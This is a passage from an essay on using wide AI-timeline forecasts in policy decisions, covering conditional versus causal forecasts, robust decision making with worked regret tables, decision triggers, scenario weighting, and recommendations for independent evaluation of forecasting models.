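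A sensitivity index can rank studies by how much they would narrow a forecast, but a funder also needs to know what each study costs and what losses a wrong decision would cause. A study that finishes after the planner has committed to a choice cannot improve that decision, however much it narrows the forecast.

### Stating the forecast conditionally

If no study can narrow a band soon enough, a forecaster can report separate results for several values of the uncertain parameter, such as Tadepalli's tail index. Readers can then judge for themselves which values are plausible.

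Conditions are most useful when they describe something the reader can choose. Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers who know an event has a 20% chance still know little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking how dates would differ under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

Such forecasts are easy to misread, because a conditional forecast is not necessarily a causal one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of asking how the economy will do if a certain party wins an election, when the person asking usually wants to know what the victory would cause. The same confusion can arise with an AI agreement. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be technically slow or fast. The agreement holds in 80% of the slow cases and 20% of the fast ones, and has no effect on progress. If the milestone arrives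 within five years in 20% of slow cases and 80% of fast ones, the forecasts are:

- If the agreement holds: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%.
- If it breaks down: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 80% = 68%.

Both forecasts are correct, but a government would be wrong to conclude that the agreement halves the risk. To estimate the agreement's effect, the forecaster has to change the agreement in the model and keep the technical difficulty the same.

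AI forecasting systems could greatly reduce the labor of conditional forecasting, since they can answer hundreds of questions that would each take a team of people weeks. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the Astral Codex Ten post, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the post expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

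### Choosing a plan that works across the range

Robust decision making starts from the available plans instead of the most likely future. An analyst simulates each plan under many combinations of parameter values and looks for a plan that performs acceptably in all or most of them. The analyst can then use scenario discovery to identify the conditions under which that plan fails, modify the plan, and retest it.

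A common measure of a plan's performance is regret, the difference between its cost and that of the best plan for the same parameter values. Suppose the earlier event, with its loss of 100, could have any probability from 10% to 90%. Full preparation costs 40 and prevents the whole loss. Partial preparation costs 15 and prevents 60% of it.

| Plan | Expected cost at 10% | At 49% | At 90% | Largest regret |
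|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 49 | 90 | 50 |
| Partial preparation | 19 | 35 | 51 | 11 |
| Full preparation | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |

Partial preparation is the best plan only in the middle of the range, but it is never far from the best. A planner who has no idea of the probability could reasonably choose it.

The main objection is that the choice of range determines the decision, as probabilities otherwise would. Doing nothing would have been cheapest across the whole range if the analyst had used 5 to 20%, and full preparation would have been cheapest if the analyst had used 70 to 95%. An analyst can make a planner pay for protection against a far-fetched possibility by including it in the range, without having to argue that it is likely. Calling a result "acceptable" involves a similar unstated judgement about how large a loss the planner should tolerate.

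I think the objection is right about the method's claim to avoid probabilities, but it does not remove the method's main practical benefit.

Doing nothing is cheapest when the probability is below 25%, partial preparation is cheapest between 25% and 62.5%, and full preparation is cheapest above that. Two planners who put the probability at 30% and 60% disagree by a factor of two, but both should choose partial preparation. They need more evidence only if their estimates fall on different sides of a threshold.

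Plans can also change over time. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing responses in advance and agreeing on observable triggers for reconsidering them, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own, or automating more than 50% of AI research. This avoids committing to full preparation before there is evidence that it is needed.

But when a trigger is based on a weakly measured quantity, it is hard to tell how close it is to being met. Kwa's range for the automated share of AI research in January 2026 was 25% to 50%, so the second trigger could have been far from being met or very close. Governments would have to decide how to measure the share before they could use the trigger. They would also need data on unreleased models, since companies can use those in research for months before releasing them.

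### Conclusions that survive every tested value

A model with very uncertain dates may still support a conclusion that holds for all the parameter values the modeller tries. In Davidson and colleagues' model, for example, the automation threshold for explosive growth was 13%, and it ranged from 8% to 28% when inputs were changed one at a time.

A conclusion that holds when inputs are changed one at a time might still fail when several change together. Setting all four inputs to their least favourable values (a β of 2 for software, 1 for hardware and 5 for general research, with a labour share of 0.7) raises the threshold for explosive growth to 36%. So within those ranges, growth explodes before AI does half the work, even though the exact threshold is very uncertain.

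The conclusion may not hold if the equations change, for example to let human work become a bottleneck. A modeller who makes such a claim should therefore list what they varied. The claim is strongest when it also holds in a model with different equations.

### Weighting scenarios to match an overall forecast

Narrative scenarios, such as those from the UK's Government Office for Science, usually have no probabilities. An analyst who has an overall forecast from another source can choose weights for the scenarios so that, combined, they agree with it. Suppose the overall forecast gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving before 2028, 40% from 2028 to 2032 and 30% later, and the analyst has three scenarios:

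| Scenario | Before 2028 | 2028 to 2032 | Later | Weight that matches the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 60% | 30% | 10% | 31% |
| Gradual progress | 20% | 50% | 30% | 54% |
| Agreement | 5% | 25% | 70% | 15% |

The weights must make each column's weighted average across the scenarios equal the overall forecast. For the period before 2028, 0.31 × 60% + 0.54 × 20% + 0.15 × 5% is about 30%. With more scenarios than periods, many sets of weights would meet this requirement, and the analyst would need another rule, such as choosing the set closest to equal weights.

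The method can also expose a gap in the scenarios. If the overall forecast gave a 70% chance before 2028, no weights could match it, because even the race scenario gives only 60%. The analyst would then have to add a faster scenario or question the forecast. The weights can also match the overall forecast and still be wrong. If that forecast is too narrow because its modeller fixed an important parameter, the weights will reproduce the error and be too low for the extreme scenarios.

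### Recommendations for better forecasting

Sarma and colleagues make eight recommendations, three of which concern the use of forecasts: treating them as a way of structuring scenarios, agreeing on triggers, and linking them to choices. The other five concern the institutions that produce the evidence:

- Fund a wider range of methods, and find out whether experts disagree about facts, models or values.
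- Have independent organisations test influential models, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes.
- Pay for continuing evaluation of AI capabilities outside the leading companies, with tests that developers have not seen.
- Monitor several indicators frequently, because annual assessments would be too slow if progress is fast.
- Improve the companies' own records of how far AI is automating AI research, in formats that they could share.

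METR's assessment nearly met the last of these but fell short of the second. It used Anthropic's internal records to measure what Sarma and colleagues call the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. But Anthropic decided what the public could see, and outsiders could not repeat the analysis. One remedy would be to give a second independent group the full evidence under the same confidentiality rules, which would test METR's judgement without revealing the details to competitors.

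Of the recommendations, comparing predictions with outcomes takes the least effort and is perhaps the most neglected. The AI Futures Project could tell that its model had failed only because the model gave a probability for something observable within three months. Forecasters can check predictions of intermediate quantities, such as the speed-up of research or the success rate on day-long tasks, long before they can score a forecast of fully automated research.

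### Does a wide band leave the decision to prior opinion?

A band that runs from next year to after 2050 may seem to support any policy. People who want strict rules can cite the early end, and people who oppose them can cite the late end. The worry is that if the evidence excludes so little, a forecast only makes its readers' existing beliefs look rigorous.

This does happen, but fixing parameters would not prevent it, because the modeller's opinion would replace the reader's and be harder to see. A wide band can also rule out some plans without giving a precise date. thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it assumes that superintelligence cannot arrive in 2027, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback.

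The band can narrow an argument without settling it. In the example of partial preparation, people whose estimates range from 30% to 60% would all make the same choice. If their estimates fall on both sides of 25%, they know which question they need to investigate. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers with identical forecasts can still reach different conclusions because their values, constraints and tolerance for risk differ. More precise forecasts would not resolve that kind of disagreement.
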